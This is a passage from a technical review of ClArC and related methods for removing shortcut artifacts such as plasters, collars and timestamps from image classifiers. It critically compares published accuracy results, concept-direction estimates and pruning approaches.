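At the input, the direction did not represent a plaster, but P-ClArC still brought both probabilities most of the way back. A correction along a meaningless direction can therefore look successful in this test.

The remaining evidence that P-ClArC removed the plaster shortcut comes from heatmaps of three mole pictures. At layer 10, relevance moved from the plasters to the moles, but at layer 4 some of the moles lost relevance too. Anders and colleagues reported probabilities on training pictures rather than the corrected network's accuracy on the held-out tenth of the data. They also did not test the corrected network on melanomas next to plasters.

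Among the experiments with natural artifacts, only the Adience one measured how many predictions P-ClArC changed on unseen pictures. The table gives the share of the uncorrected network's errors that P-ClArC fixed, and the share of the network's correct answers that P-ClArC turned into errors.

| Layer | Men: errors fixed | Men: correct answers spoiled | Women: errors fixed | Women: correct answers spoiled |
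|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 15.7% | 0.7% | 7.6% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The correction fixed a larger share of the errors than it spoiled of the correct answers, but there were many more correct answers, so overall accuracy fell. It was meant to stop the network from mistaking women with collars for men, so the results for women matter most. At layer 10, it fixed 3.1% of the errors on women and spoiled 0.9% of the correct answers. Accuracy for women would therefore have risen only if the uncorrected network had misclassified more than 22% of them, which is very unlikely given an overall accuracy of 94%.

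The correction also fixed the most errors at the input, where adding the collar direction had lowered the probability of "male" instead of raising it. The number of changed predictions therefore doesn't show whether a correction removed the artifact it was meant to remove. Anders and colleagues call their Adience results mixed and attribute this to the collar direction, which they had learned only from men. They did not report accuracy separately for women with collars, the minority group the correction was meant to help.

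The claim to have freed the models from artifacts is best supported for those the researchers could reproduce in pixels, such as the digit colours, the jigsaw pattern and the Chinese characters. For plasters, collars and mannequin heads, they showed that the networks no longer responded to a direction in their activations, and used heatmaps to argue that this direction represented the artifact.

### Assumptions about the direction

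If the linear classifier in the two-unit example returns v = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), its direction is off by about 37 degrees. The mean clean mole is at (1, 0), so P-ClArC then sets every artifact component to 0.6. The mole scores 1.00, the mole with a plaster 0.52, the melanoma 0.68 and the melanoma with a plaster 0.20. All four scores are positive, so the network classifies every picture as a mole, including the clean melanoma it used to classify correctly. The damage would usually be smaller in a real layer, which has many more units with the valid evidence spread over them. Even so, v has to be close to orthogonal to the valid features as well as close to the artifact direction.

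P-ClArC moves every picture, with or without the artifact. Clean pictures stay nearly unchanged only if they all have nearly the same artifact component. If clean moles ranged from 0 to 2 along v, perhaps because v also reflects skin tone, the projection would move them all to their mean along v and erase that variation. Delzer and Bender warn that small datasets and entangled representations make near-orthogonality less likely, and that choosing a suitable layer may take extensive tuning.

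P-ClArC also applies the same projection to all classes, although an artifact for one class can be a valid feature of another. For example, a person's upper body is a poor reason to predict "swimming trunks" but could be a reasonable one to predict "jersey". P-ClArC cannot remove the feature for only one of them because it acts before the network predicts a class. A-ClArC, as Anders and colleagues use it, also trains the later layers to ignore the feature for every class.

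The method also needs at least one class with examples both with and without the artifact. If every mole picture had a plaster, the method would have no clean mole pictures from which to learn the direction.

### Penalising pixels instead

An alternative is to mark the artifact's pixels and train the network not to use them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced a penalty for this in *Right for the Right Reasons*, which Schramowski and colleagues later adapted for the beet-leaf networks. The original uses gradients with respect to the pixels instead of a hidden layer's activations, and has no weights for unequal class sizes. It penalises gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding them on relevant ones because even relevant pixels can rightly have small gradients when a picture lies far from the decision boundary.

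They tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, a version of the handwritten digits with a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner. The square's brightness was 255 − 25y for the digit y in the training pictures, but random in the test pictures. A small network reached 96% test accuracy on the ordinary digits. With the squares, it reached 99.6% on the training pictures but only 55% on the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits.

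This is a good test because the correlation is absent from the test pictures and the measure is accuracy. It is also a favourable case, because a person can mark the square exactly and the square rarely overlaps the digit.

The penalty's strength, λ₁, is hard to choose by validation because the validation images usually contain the same artifact. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the penalty and the ordinary training loss are of similar size. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ₁ reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

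The method needs more detailed labels than ClArC, since a person must mark pixels instead of only noting whether the artifact is present, but not every image needs them. In a toy dataset of tiny coloured images, two rules predicted the class, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels used by that rule in about 5% of the images made the network switch to the other. When every training batch included marked images, 50 marked images (0.2% of the dataset) were enough.

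Ross and colleagues also describe a version that needs no marking by hand. After training a network, they automatically mark the pixels with the largest gradients, train a second network that must avoid them, and repeat. On Decoy MNIST, the second network reached the accuracy for ordinary digits, although some later networks went back to using the squares. A person still has to decide which networks use valid reasons.

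Pixel masks suit artifacts with a fixed outline, such as watermarks, borders and squares, but not a colour that covers the object itself. In a blue zero, the same pixels carry both shape and colour, so penalising them would discourage the network from using either. A direction in a hidden layer can in principle separate the two. ClArC is also easier to apply to a finished model, because P-ClArC does not require retraining the network. Anders and colleagues did not compare ClArC with a pixel penalty, so we cannot tell from their experiments which approach corrects a given artifact better.

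They do object to penalties of this kind, because a heatmap can change without the predictions changing. Suppose a watermark is always either absent (0) or fully visible (1). A network could contain a hidden unit that stays at 0 until the watermark's brightness reaches 0.45, rises to 1 by 0.55 and then stays there. The unit's slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the gradient is zero on every real picture. The network would satisfy the penalty while its prediction still depended fully on the watermark.

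Delzer and Bender describe a 2020 method by Laura Rieger and colleagues as similar to that of Ross and colleagues. Rieger's method penalises contextual decomposition scores, which measure the joint contribution of a group of inputs, instead of gradients. This penalty should be harder to satisfy with the hidden unit above, because the unit's output depends on whether the watermark is present, even where its slope is zero. The general objection still applies, because this method also penalises an explanation.

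Ross and colleagues measured accuracy on digits with random squares, so their Decoy MNIST result does not depend on explanations. The objection applies less to P-ClArC as a method, because the method changes the activations themselves. But the evidence that it removed plasters and collars, rather than a neighbouring feature, comes largely from heatmaps.

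## Estimating the artifact's direction and penalising reliance on it (2022–2025)

Every version of Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) that works on a hidden layer depends on the concept activation vector (CAV) v. Anders and colleagues took v from the weights of a linear classifier that separates images with and without the artifact. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) argue that these weights often point in the wrong direction, and they propose a simpler estimate. A revised version of their preprint appeared in 2025. In *From Hope to Safety*, largely the same team (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) added a version of ClArC that trains the network not to respond to v.

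### Why a classifier's weights miss the artifact

A linear classifier only has to tell the two sets of pictures apart, and it may do this best by using units that the artifact does not affect. Suppose that a layer has two units with activations a₁ and a₂. Let q be 1 for a picture with the artifact and 0 for one without it, and let n be an unrelated property that varies between pictures, such as the lighting:

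$$a_1 = q + n, \qquad a_2 = n$$

Adding the artifact to a picture raises a₁ by 1 and leaves a₂ unchanged, so the artifact's true direction is (1, 0). But a₁ also contains the noise n, which makes it a poor sign of the artifact on its own. The difference a₁ − a₂ equals q exactly, so the ideal classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second weight only cancels the noise in a₁, and the weight vector is 45 degrees away from the artifact's direction.

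This matters for the projective version, P-ClArC. With v = (1, −1)/√2, the projection moves a picture with the artifact from (1 + n, n) to (n + ½, n + ½). Half of the artifact's effect stays in the first unit, and the other half moves to the second. A next layer that adds the two units still receives 2n + 1, the same as before the correction. With v = (1, 0), the projection removes the artifact by giving the first unit the same value for every picture.

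The size of the error depends on the noise. If each unit also has independent noise as strong as the shared noise n, the best weights are (1, −½), which are still 27 degrees off. For noise that is correlated between two units, Pahde and colleagues prove that tilting the weights in this way improves the expected objective of logistic regression and, in large enough samples, of a support vector machine (SVM). *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) similarly argues that if the direction of the noise rotates while the signal stays the same, the weights of a linear neuron rotate with the noise.

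Differences in scale between units cause another error. If the first unit's values become 1,000 times larger, so does the artifact's effect on it, but a classifier needs only a thousandth of the weight to use that effect. Weights of (1, 0.1), which are 6 degrees off the artifact's direction, would become (0.001, 0.1), which are 89 degrees off. Rescaling all units to a common range first would prevent this, but Pahde and colleagues report that people who compute CAVs commonly skip this step.

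### The pattern CAV

Pahde and colleagues reverse the regression. Instead of predicting q from all the activations together, they predict each unit's activation from q. The slopes of these separate regressions form the pattern CAV:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{cov}(a, q)}{\text{var}(q)}$$

In the example, n is unrelated to q, so the covariance of a₂ with q is 0 and the covariance of a₁ with q equals the variance of q. The result is (1, 0), the true direction.

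For a label that is either 0 or 1, the formula reduces to a subtraction. Suppose a share p of the pictures contains the artifact, and write Δ for the mean activation of these pictures minus the mean activation of the others. The pictures with the artifact lie on average (1 − p)Δ from the overall mean, and their label lies 1 − p above its mean. For the other pictures, the distances are −pΔ and −p. The covariance is therefore

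$$p\,(1-p)^2\,\Delta + (1-p)\,p^2\,\Delta = p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

The variance of q is p(1 − p), so the pattern CAV is Δ. It has no regularisation strength to tune. If v points along Δ, the P-ClArC projection gives both sets of pictures the same mean activation.

Brain-imaging researchers have used the same idea since Stefan Haufe and colleagues described the problem in 2014. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses the covariance of each brain connection with a prediction model's output to interpret the model, because the weights would also highlight connections that only cancel noise.

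The pattern CAV is unaffected by n only if n is unrelated to q. If people mostly photographed plasters in dim light, the second unit would also differ between the two sets, and the pattern CAV would partly encode dimness. As Delzer and Bender note, both sets must therefore still come from the same class.

### How close the estimates come to the true direction

To know the true direction, the researchers planted the artifacts themselves. They ran each picture through the network with and without the artifact and measured the cosine similarity between the change in activations and the CAV, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Dreyer and colleagues did this in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 for three artifacts, described below. The pattern CAV's similarity to the average change was above 0.9, while SVMs and three other linear methods stayed below 0.6. Pahde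 and colleagues found that the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. As expected, the SVM weights were better at separating pictures with the artifact from those without it.

The test favours the pattern CAV. When researchers add an artifact to randomly chosen pictures of a class, the difference between the means with and without it estimates the average change the artifact causes, which the test also uses as the truth. High similarity therefore mainly shows that there were enough pictures, not how well the pattern CAV would find the direction of natural plasters or collars, which may come with other differences. The low similarity of the classifier weights is more informative, because the SVM was trained on the same favourable data.

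The comparison also weakens some of the earlier evidence for ClArC. Anders and colleagues had used heatmaps of the linear classifier to argue that a direction represented a plaster or a mannequin head. In the three cases with planted artifacts, Dreyer and colleagues found that heatmaps of the different CAVs highlighted the artifact about equally well, even though the directions differed greatly. A convincing heatmap is therefore not enough to show that v is accurate.

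A wrong direction can also make a network look less dependent on a feature than it is. Among pictures that contain a concept, the TCAV score is the share for which a small step along v raises the class output. A score of 0.5 suggests no consistent effect. Pahde and colleagues tested the score on computer-drawn birds from ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a particular yellow beak, with all other parts random. A network has to use that part, so the score should be far from 0.5. Pattern CAVs gave the most extreme score possible for VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, but CAVs taken from classifier weights did not. For ResNet-18, every kind of CAV gave the most extreme score.

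Classifier weights are still better for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. Pahde and colleagues recommend the pattern CAV for applications that need the direction itself, which include all forms of ClArC.

### Penalising the slope along the direction

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), the method of Dreyer and colleagues, applies the idea of Ross and colleagues' pixel penalty to a hidden layer. It continues training the layers above v with an additional loss. Write a for a picture's activations in the chosen layer and f for the part of the network above it, which turns a into one output per class. The loss for each picture is

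$$L_{\text{RR}} = \left( \nabla_a \left[\, m \cdot f(a) \,\right] \cdot v \right)^2$$

The gradient ∇ lists how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each unit. Its dot product with v is how fast the output changes when the activations move in the artifact's direction. Squaring this slope penalises positive and negative values alike.

In the two-unit example of the previous section, the network scored a mole as x₁ + x₂, where the second unit responded to plasters. The gradient is (1, 1), the artifact's direction v is (0, 1), and the penalty is 1. Training can bring the penalty to 0 only by removing the second unit's weight, but it can also adjust the remaining weights to keep the classification accurate. P-ClArC also removes the second unit's influence, but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

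The vector m assigns a weight to each class. If all weights were 1, slopes of 3, −2 and −1 along v for three classes would cancel, and the penalty would be 0 although every class depends on the artifact. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each class a random weight of 1 or −1 for every picture. The penalty in this example is then 0, 4, 16 or 36, depending on the signs. Its average is 14, the sum of the squared slopes (3² + 2² + 1²), so on average the slopes don't cancel. In their experiments, random signs were only slightly better than equal weights.

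RR-ClArC can restrict the correction to one class by giving that class a weight of 1 and all others 0. P-ClArC and A-ClArC, the augmentative version, cannot do this. Dreyer and colleagues tested the difference with timestamps they had added to pictures of tench, a fish. They picked the 20 other ImageNet classes whose outputs rose most when a picture had a timestamp, such as digital clock, web site and comic book. For VGG-16, A-ClArC and P-ClArC clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures of these classes. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy when the penalty applied only to tench, but not when it applied to all classes.

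However, a classifier picks the class with the highest output. If the penalty applies only to the "tench" output, a timestamp could still lead to a "tench" prediction by lowering the outputs of the other classes.

The total loss is the usual classification loss plus λ times the penalty. Dreyer and colleagues tried values of λ from 50 to 10¹² and chose one for each network and dataset using validation pictures. Some were very large, including 10⁸ for VGG-16 on X-rays and 5 × 10¹¹ for EfficientNet-B0, probably because the slopes are tiny and squaring makes them smaller still. As λ rose, accuracy on pictures with the artifact improved and then fell.

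Like A-ClArC, RR-ClArC keeps the layers up to v frozen, which saves time because the gradient has to be computed only down to that layer. RR-ClArC increased the training time for VGG-16 by about 20% on average, while the pixel penalty increased it by about 73%. For EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions, the pixel penalty made training 13 times as long, while RR-ClArC added less than 3%.

### Comparison with the earlier corrections

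Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets:

- **Bone Age:** X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups. The researchers brightened 20% of the pictures in one group.
- **ISIC 2019:** the skin-lesion photographs. They hid a text message in the last two or three bits of each pixel value in 8% to 12.5% of the melanoma pictures, which is barely visible to people.
- **ImageNet:** they put timestamps on half of the tench pictures. To make the networks more sensitive to them, they also put timestamps on 0.1% of the pictures from all classes and relabelled these as tench, which makes this artifact partly a backdoor.
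- **CelebA:** celebrity photographs, classified by whether the person is blond. Here the artifact is natural, since people with collars are rarely blond.

They fine-tuned VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 for ten epochs with each method, and fine-tuned an uncorrected network for the same number of epochs. P-ClArC started from that network. All three versions of ClArC used the pattern CAV. The pixel penalty used exact masks for the timestamps, automatically generated masks for the collars, and masks covering the whole picture for the other two artifacts.

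Each cell gives the accuracy (%) on clean test pictures, then on biased ones. The biased pictures all have the planted artifact, except for CelebA, where they are the test pictures with collars.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Pixel penalty | P-ClArC | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 77.8 / 69.0 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 75.1 / 46.3 | 74.5 / 47.9 | 75.0 / 70.7 | 74.8 / 57.4 | 71.1 / 74.2 |
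| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2 / 44.3 | 78.4 / 49.6 | 65.2 / 35.1 | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.6 / 70.3 |
| ISIC 2019, VGG-16 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 74.3 / 57.0 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet-18 | 81.8 / 56.8 | 78.7 / 61.1 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 77.1 / 65.0 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 78.7 / 75.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
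| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 66.7 / 52.9 | 66.4 / 59.1 | 67.0 / 61.7 | 65.0 / 63.3 | 66.5 / 64.0 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| CelebA, VGG-16 | 93.7 / 82.8 | 93.7 / 91.2 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.0 / 90.4 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 96.8 / 58.3 | 95.5 / 74.7 | 96.5 / 64.4 | 96.1 / 62.9 | 95.8 / 75.3 |
| CelebA, EfficientNet-B0 | 96.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 75.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 | 96.7 / 60.6 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

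RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on biased pictures in eleven of the twelve settings and tied with P-ClArC in the other. Its lead over A-ClArC ranged from less than 1 to about 17 points.

P-ClArC was unreliable. It nearly matched RR-ClArC for VGG-16 on the X-rays, but it cut the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions from 84.2% to 19.7%. Such a drop can happen when v also carries valid evidence.

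The pixel penalty helped VGG-16 and ResNet-18 little on the X-rays, as expected when the mask covers the whole image, including valid features. For collars, it did nearly as well as RR-ClArC. The two methods differ there by 0.6 to 2 points, and each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3 points, so the experiments do not show which method is better for that artifact. The standard errors for the X-rays and skin lesions are about what the size of the test set alone would produce, which suggests that they do not include the variation between training runs.

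Dreyer and colleagues' claim that RR-ClArC does not significantly hurt accuracy on clean pictures is too generous for some settings. EfficientNet-B0 lost 5.5 points on clean skin lesions and 4.6 points on clean celebrity photographs, and ResNet-18 lost 4 points on clean X-rays. Clean pictures in the two medical datasets contain no artifact, so most of the loss there probably comes from valid features that overlap with v, as Dreyer and colleagues also expect.

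Pahde and colleagues then changed only the direction used in RR-ClArC. They tested it on the brightened X-rays and on melanoma pictures, this time with timestamps on 1% of them. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on clean and biased test pictures.

| Artifact and network | Uncorrected | SVM weights | Pattern CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, VGG-16 | 78 / 50 | 69 / 70 | 78 / 75 |
| Brightness, ResNet-18 | 76 / 48 | 74 / 73 | 75 / 67 |
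| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 79 / 46 | 79 / 50 | 74 / 61 |
| Timestamp, VGG-16 | 82 / 28 | 81 / 36 | 80 / 69 |
| Timestamp, ResNet-18 | 84 / 54 | 82 / 59 | 76 / 73 |
| Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | 87 / 55 | 87 / 54 | 86 / 61 |

The networks were more accurate on biased pictures with the pattern CAV than with SVM weights in five of the six cases, most clearly for VGG-16 with timestamps. The exception was ResNet-18 on the X-rays, which Pahde and colleagues think may be due to other relevant signals correlated with the artifact. The pattern CAV lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean skin lesions by 8 points, compared with 2 for SVM weights.

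Pahde and colleagues also ran a test missing from the earlier plaster experiments. They cut plasters, rulers and skin markings out of ISIC 2019 pictures and pasted them onto test pictures. For VGG-16, pasted plasters lowered accuracy from 83% to 75%, and RR-ClArC raised it to 79% with the pattern CAV and to 78% with SVM weights. With pasted rulers, the pattern CAV raised accuracy from 72% to 79% and SVM weights raised it to 74%. No correction helped with skin markings. For EfficientNet-B0, the pattern CAV lowered accuracy from 82% to 79% with pasted plasters and from 87% to 84% on clean pictures.

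These gains on natural artifacts are much smaller than those on planted ones, partly because the plasters harmed the networks less. The automatic cut-outs are also imperfect. The accuracies cover all lesion types together, so they do not measure how often a corrected network still mistakes a melanoma next to a plaster for a mole.

### A small slope and a large effect

RR-ClArC is open to the objection that Anders and colleagues raised against pixel penalties, because it penalises the slope only at the activations of the training pictures. Suppose that the network for moles has the following score, where r(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise:

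$$x_1 + r(x_2 - 1) - r(x_2 - 3)$$

Clean pictures have x₂ = 0 and pictures with plasters have x₂ = 4. The score is flat along x₂ at both values, so the penalty is 0. But the score rises by 2 between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Adding a plaster to a picture of a melanoma with x₁ = −1 therefore raises its score from −1 to 1, and the network classifies it as a mole.

The penalty gives the weakest assurance for melanomas next to plasters. If plasters occur only in the non-melanoma class, the training data contain no such pictures, so training penalises the slope for melanomas only where there is no plaster.

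Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, studied this problem for input features. They trained a small network on two-dimensional points and penalised its slope along the second feature, which it was supposed to ignore. The decision boundary ran parallel to that feature at every training point but curved in between. It became straight only when they also strongly penalised large weights, which makes the whole function smoother and can reduce accuracy. For a simpler type of model, they proved that even if the slope is zero at all training points, the output can still change when the ignored feature changes, by an amount that grows with the size of that change. Only a smoother function reduces this effect.

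Neither Dreyer et al. nor Pahde et al. studied this effect separately, but Dreyer et al. report the numbers needed for a first check. They measured the average size of the slope along v on pictures with the artifact, before and after correction. The table compares these averages with the gap in accuracy between clean and biased pictures for RR-ClArC.

| Dataset and network | Slope left after correction | Gap before (points) | Gap after (points) |
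|---|---|---|---|
| Bone Age, VGG-16 | 8% | 29.0 | 1.1 |
| Bone Age, ResNet-18 | 2% | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Bone Age, EfficientNet-B0 | 4% | 33.9 | 7.3 |
| ISIC 2019, VGG-16 | 3% | 41.3 | 17.3 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet-18 | 1% | 25.0 | 7.3 |
| ISIC 2019, EfficientNet-B0 | 2% | 21.3 | 3.1 |

The slope almost vanished in every case, but the accuracy gap did not. VGG-16 kept the largest share of its slope on the X-rays, where the gap nearly closed. It kept a smaller share on the skin lesions, yet its accuracy there was still 17.3 points lower when the hidden message was present. A small slope along v therefore does not reliably indicate how much the whole artifact affects the model.

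Besides curvature, another possible reason is that the artifact changes each picture's activations in a slightly different direction, which for some pictures is far from v. A black timestamp on a dark background, for example, barely changes anything. A network can be insensitive to v and still respond to the part of the change that v misses. Pahde and colleagues measured this by computing TCAV scores with each picture's actual change in place of v. After correction with the pattern CAV, the score's distance from 0.5 fell from 0.29 to 0.14 for VGG-16 on brightened X-rays, but only from 0.39 to 0.38 for EfficientNet-B0 with timestamps. The score counts only the sign of each slope, so these values show that the networks still responded consistently to the artifact, but not how strongly.

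To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to add the artifact's effect gradually, first along v and then along the picture's actual change, and record the output at each step. Neither paper includes such a test. Accuracy on pictures with the complete artifact reflects both problems, so it is the better measure of success when researchers can produce such pictures.

Heo and colleagues propose training the network to classify images correctly after larger changes to their irrelevant features. This works less well when there are many irrelevant features, because training cannot try every combination. Their best results came from combining this method with the slope penalty. A-ClArC does something similar in a hidden layer, where it moves the activations along v by the full size of the artifact. It has only one direction to cover, so the difficulty with many features should matter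 less. Dreyer and colleagues treated A-ClArC and the penalty as competing methods and did not test them together.

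## Side effects of correction, and methods that limit them (2023–2026)

Correcting a network for an artifact can worsen predictions that never depended on it. The projective version of Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC) did this to one of Dreyer and colleagues' skin-lesion networks. P-ClArC avoids harming predictions on clean images only if the valid features are orthogonal to the artifact's direction v.

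Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, tested whether clean images also activate artifact directions. They trained a ResNet-18 on computer-drawn birds, with a green box in the background as a planted backdoor for one of two classes. Clean birds of that class also activated the box's direction. In a skin-lesion network, clean pictures with pale skin or white patches activated the direction for light reflections. In a network with ten planted artifacts, the cosine similarity between an artifact's direction and the average direction of a class reached 0.90.

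### Correcting only some of the pictures

Bareeva and colleagues therefore proposed Reactive ClArC (R-ClArC), which leaves a picture alone unless a condition holds. For each picture x, a rule r(x) returns the set of artifacts to suppress, which may be empty. With a as the picture's activations in the chosen layer, the correction is

$$h_r(a) = \begin{cases} a - V (V^{\top} V)^{-1} V^{\top} (a - z) & \text{if } r(x) \text{ contains at least one artifact} \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

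The columns of V are the directions of the artifacts in r(x), and z is the mean activation of pictures that contain none of them. For a single direction of length 1, the first line is the P-ClArC formula. The inverse matters when several directions are not perpendicular, because projecting them out one after another would bring back part of the first artifact while removing the second.

The network first classifies the picture as usual. If the rule returns an artifact, the layers above the correction run again on the changed activations. Bareeva and colleagues tested three conditions:

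- **Predicted class:** the correction runs only if the network predicts a class linked to the artifact, such as "mole" for plasters.
- **Artifact present:** the correction runs only if a linear classifier in the same layer detects the artifact.
- **Both:** the correction runs only if the two conditions hold together.

With the class condition, a network could ignore the stripes of show-jumping hurdles when it predicts "horse" and still use stripes to recognise a zebra.

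Applying the correction only when a condition is met does not make v more accurate. In the earlier two-unit example, where v was off by 37 degrees, P-ClArC made the network classify every picture as a mole. With a perfect plaster detector, R-ClArC would leave the clean melanoma unchanged, and the network would classify it correctly again. R-ClArC would still shift the melanoma with a plaster to a score of 0.20, and the network would classify it as a mole.

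### Clean accuracy with and without the condition

In the main bird test, Bareeva and colleagues sampled ten classes and placed up to ten different background objects in half of the training pictures of one class. For skin lesions (ISIC 2019), they corrected three natural artifacts (plasters, skin markings and reflections). The table shows percent accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
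|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, VGG-16 | 91.8 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 93.3 | 3.6 | 93.3 | 92.6 | 93.3 |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 | 10.7 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| Lesions, VGG-16 | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| Lesions, ResNet-18 | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Lesions, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

Projecting out all ten bird artifacts at once left accuracy between 3.6% and 10.7%, when guessing would achieve 10%. Every condition brought back most of the loss. This alone is a weak result, because a condition that never held would preserve clean accuracy perfectly. The researchers therefore also pasted a reflection onto every lesion test picture:

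| Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The class condition clearly improved all three networks. The combined condition, which Bareeva and colleagues favour for clean pictures, gained a negligible 0.2 points on ResNet-18. Their statement that R-ClArC consistently outperforms the uncorrected networks here is too strong, because the artifact condition lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 4 points.

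The class condition fails on the two-class bird task with the green box. P-ClArC made ResNet-18 misclassify many clean birds of the box's class, and its clean accuracy fell from 98.8% to 40.1%. The class condition gave the same 40.1%, because it triggers the correction for exactly those birds. The artifact condition kept clean accuracy at 97.6% and raised accuracy on pictures with the box from 12.1% to 97.0%. For VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, however, no variant beat the uncorrected network on pictures with the box. R-ClArC limited the damage for these two networks, but the projection it uses did not remove the backdoor.

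These experiments also used better directions than most users could obtain, because the researchers computed v from pairs of pictures with and without a pasted artifact. For plasters in EfficientNet-B0, that direction had a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the change a pasted plaster causes. A direction computed from the dataset's own plaster pictures had a similarity of −0.08, so it was unrelated to that change. The pattern CAV's good results on planted artifacts may therefore not carry over to natural ones.

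### When the artifact detector errs

If the detector misses an artifact, the network keeps its biased prediction. A clean image that the detector wrongly flags goes through the projection and is subject to all its side effects.

Bareeva and colleagues attribute the weak result of VGG-16 on pasted reflections to missed artifacts. The artifact condition reached 27.6%, compared with 56.8% for unconditional correction. The relevance maps fit this explanation, since the reflection received 46.3% of the relevance in the uncorrected network, 38.6% with the artifact condition and 21.1% after P-ClArC.

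Yet on held-out data the same detector had an accuracy of 93.4%. This figure overstates its performance, because the data contained up to five pictures without the artifact for each picture with it, so a detector that always answered "absent" could score up to 83%. The detector had also learned from natural reflections, which occur mostly in one class, whereas the test used reflections pasted onto every kind of lesion. A correction is meant for pictures where an artifact appears in an unfamiliar class, so a detector needs testing on such pictures too.

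### When the user's data do not contain the artifact

Every method so far needs examples of the artifact. Someone who downloads a trained network may have only a few hundred images, none with a watermark or plaster. The relevance maps then look valid, there is no suspicious group for spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find, and the user cannot compute v.

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, address this case by weakening whatever the clean pictures do not use. In simplified form, their method, explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM), replaces each old weight w_old on the output a_i of unit i with the weight w that minimises

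$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]\,(w - w_{\text{old}})^2 + \lambda w^2$$

The average 𝔼 runs over the user's clean pictures. The first term penalises changes to what the unit contributes on those pictures, and the second penalises any reliance on the unit. The solution multiplies every weight that leaves unit i by the same factor:

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}$$

A unit that is often strongly active keeps nearly all its influence, while one that is always inactive loses it. In the two-unit example, clean moles are at (1, 0) and clean melanomas at (−1, 0). With λ = 0.25, the factors are 0.8 for the valid feature and 0 for the plaster unit. The score becomes 0.8x₁, so the network correctly classifies a melanoma next to a plaster, even though the user never saw a plaster.

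Scaling single units fails if the artifact shares its units with valid features. For example, a plaster might raise two units equally, while the valid feature raises one and lowers the other. Both units are active on clean pictures, so scaling keeps both, along with the plaster's effect. A second version, PCA-EGEM, first rotates the activations to their principal components, the directions along which the clean pictures vary most, then scales each component and rotates back. In the example, the difference between the units varies on clean pictures but their sum does not, so PCA-EGEM suppresses the sum and, with it, the plaster's effect.

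The user still has to choose λ without any images that would reveal the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues choose the strongest pruning that lowers accuracy on clean validation images by no more than a set limit. They used a limit of 5% and recommend 1% to 5%.

They tested the method with 700 correctly classified clean pictures per class, then put the artifact on every test picture.

| Task | Artifact and its share of the affected class in training | Result of PCA-EGEM |
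|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | three pixels in the corner of the eights, 70% | the artifact made virtually no difference, while the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy |
| Skin lesions | plasters next to moles, 1.5% | more than 10 points better with plasters, clean accuracy kept |
| ImageNet, carton against crate, envelope or packet | watermark and web address, 43.8% | most robust method, except that full retraining did better against envelopes |
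| ImageNet, mountain bike against tandem | grey border, 2.8% | no gain, as with every other method |

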